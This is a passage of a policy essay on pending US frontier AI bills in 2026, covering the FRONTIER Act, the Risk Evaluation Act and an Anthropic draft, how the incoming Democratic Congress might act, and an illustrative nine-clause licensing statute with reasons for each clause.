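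On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the count includes any substantial later modification. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting the training in two. PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes bills, says the bill also provides for annual outside audits, licensed independent verifiers and an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

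Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would make the most powerful developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Participation would be mandatory, but the models would not need to pass. The bill leaves the bigger decision, whether to set up permanent oversight, to Congress. The department would have to send Congress a plan for it within 360 days and update the plan at least once a year, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

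Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that under this draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. To get one, the department would have to show that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control was about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage, and that this was foreseeable. Safety advocates called this weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

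| Proposal | Who examines models | Strongest new power over a developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Existing agencies and industry | None | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside auditors | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Introduced; not law |
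| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | No release without taking part in tests | Introduced; not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A court can block a model at Commerce's request | Not introduced |

The commerce secretary can suspend a model within hours, but the president can fire a secretary who refuses to suspend a critic's model. A judge gives the developer a hearing but may need days to understand the evidence, and by then people could have copied the model's weights. A short suspension by the secretary, followed by a judge's decision, would address both concerns.

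### What changes in January 2027

Congress made little progress on AI legislation before the election. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

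All the pending bills die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. If every Democrat supports an AI bill and every member votes, they will need:

- 60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster.
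- 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators to override a veto.
- 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act within months, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat may discredit his advisers and because AI companies will soften their opposition. Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable. Trump's signature is harder to predict, since he called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. But he wants Congress to override state laws, and Democrats could offer some preemption in return for binding safety rules.

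Democrats will gain other powers regardless of what Trump signs. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, spending negotiations and the ability to block nominees. For example, committee chairs can subpoena the unpublished framework for testing frontier models, although the White House may resist. If Congress extends the Defense Production Act only briefly this month, the new majority can also demand limits on its use against AI companies in exchange for the next extension.

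The majority may still disagree about which members should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A temporary panel that drafts a bill and then closes would be less likely to grow close to the industry than the permanent atomic energy committee was.

### The licensing example as a statute

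A licensing law could have nine main clauses. The numbers are illustrative, and some come from the 2026 bills.

1. *Nobody may release a frontier model in the United States, or publish its weights, without a license from the Frontier Model Office.* The president's order had no statute behind it, and the FTC would have had to find a license in the word "unfair". This clause gives the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine demands.

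2. *A frontier model is one whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 operations. The Office may move the line by rule to anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. Any other change needs a joint resolution of Congress, with a guaranteed vote within 60 days.* The Office could keep up with more efficient training, but it could not extend the license to ordinary software companies by itself.

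3. *The Office must grant a license unless evidence, including test results, shows a substantial risk that the model will cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through a weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. It may not consider the model's political answers or the developer's public statements.* The 1912 radio law gave the secretary no grounds for refusing a license. This clause supplies some, which also satisfies the nondelegation doctrine, and it makes it harder to punish a critic.

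4. *The Office must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons, leaving out secrets. If it is late, the developer may offer the model from its own servers but may not publish the weights.* The encryption rules had no firm deadlines, so officials could defeat an application by ignoring it. The clause treats weights differently because the Office could still order a developer to switch off a model on its own servers.

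5. *The Office decides each application itself and has no duty to promote AI.* The president can fire its head, but the Office must still follow the Administrative Procedure Act and defend its decisions in court. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience is the reason for keeping promotion elsewhere.

6. *The president may hold back one model for up to 30 days after sending Congress a written finding of imminent danger. A longer hold needs a court order.* A president facing an emergency would no longer have to rely on Article II, as Truman did, and could not turn the emergency into a permanent system.

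7. *Violators owe up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general, any state attorney general, and anyone whom an unlicensed model injures may sue. No official's promise of nonenforcement prevents the others from suing.* In the TikTok case, one official could suspend the whole law. A developer with this many possible opponents would be unwise to rely on a friendly letter from the Justice Department.

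8. *States may not require their own licenses for these models, but their other laws stay in force.* Congress can override state law in this way, whereas Trump's 2025 order could only threaten lawsuits and funding cuts.

9. *The president's power under clause 6 expires after three years, and lapses earlier whenever a required report to Congress is more than 30 days late. The license requirement has no expiry date.* If the requirement itself expired, a president who disliked it could end it by vetoing the renewal. The emergency power is the part a president will want to keep, so the expiry date and the reporting condition belong there.

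Developers who publish weights would probably still challenge the law under the First Amendment. The narrow grounds in clause 3 and the deadline in clause 4 would help the government defend it. A president could also appoint a head of the Office who approved everything. The Senate could refuse to confirm such a nominee, and the published reasons would show Congress how carefully the Office judged the models it licensed.
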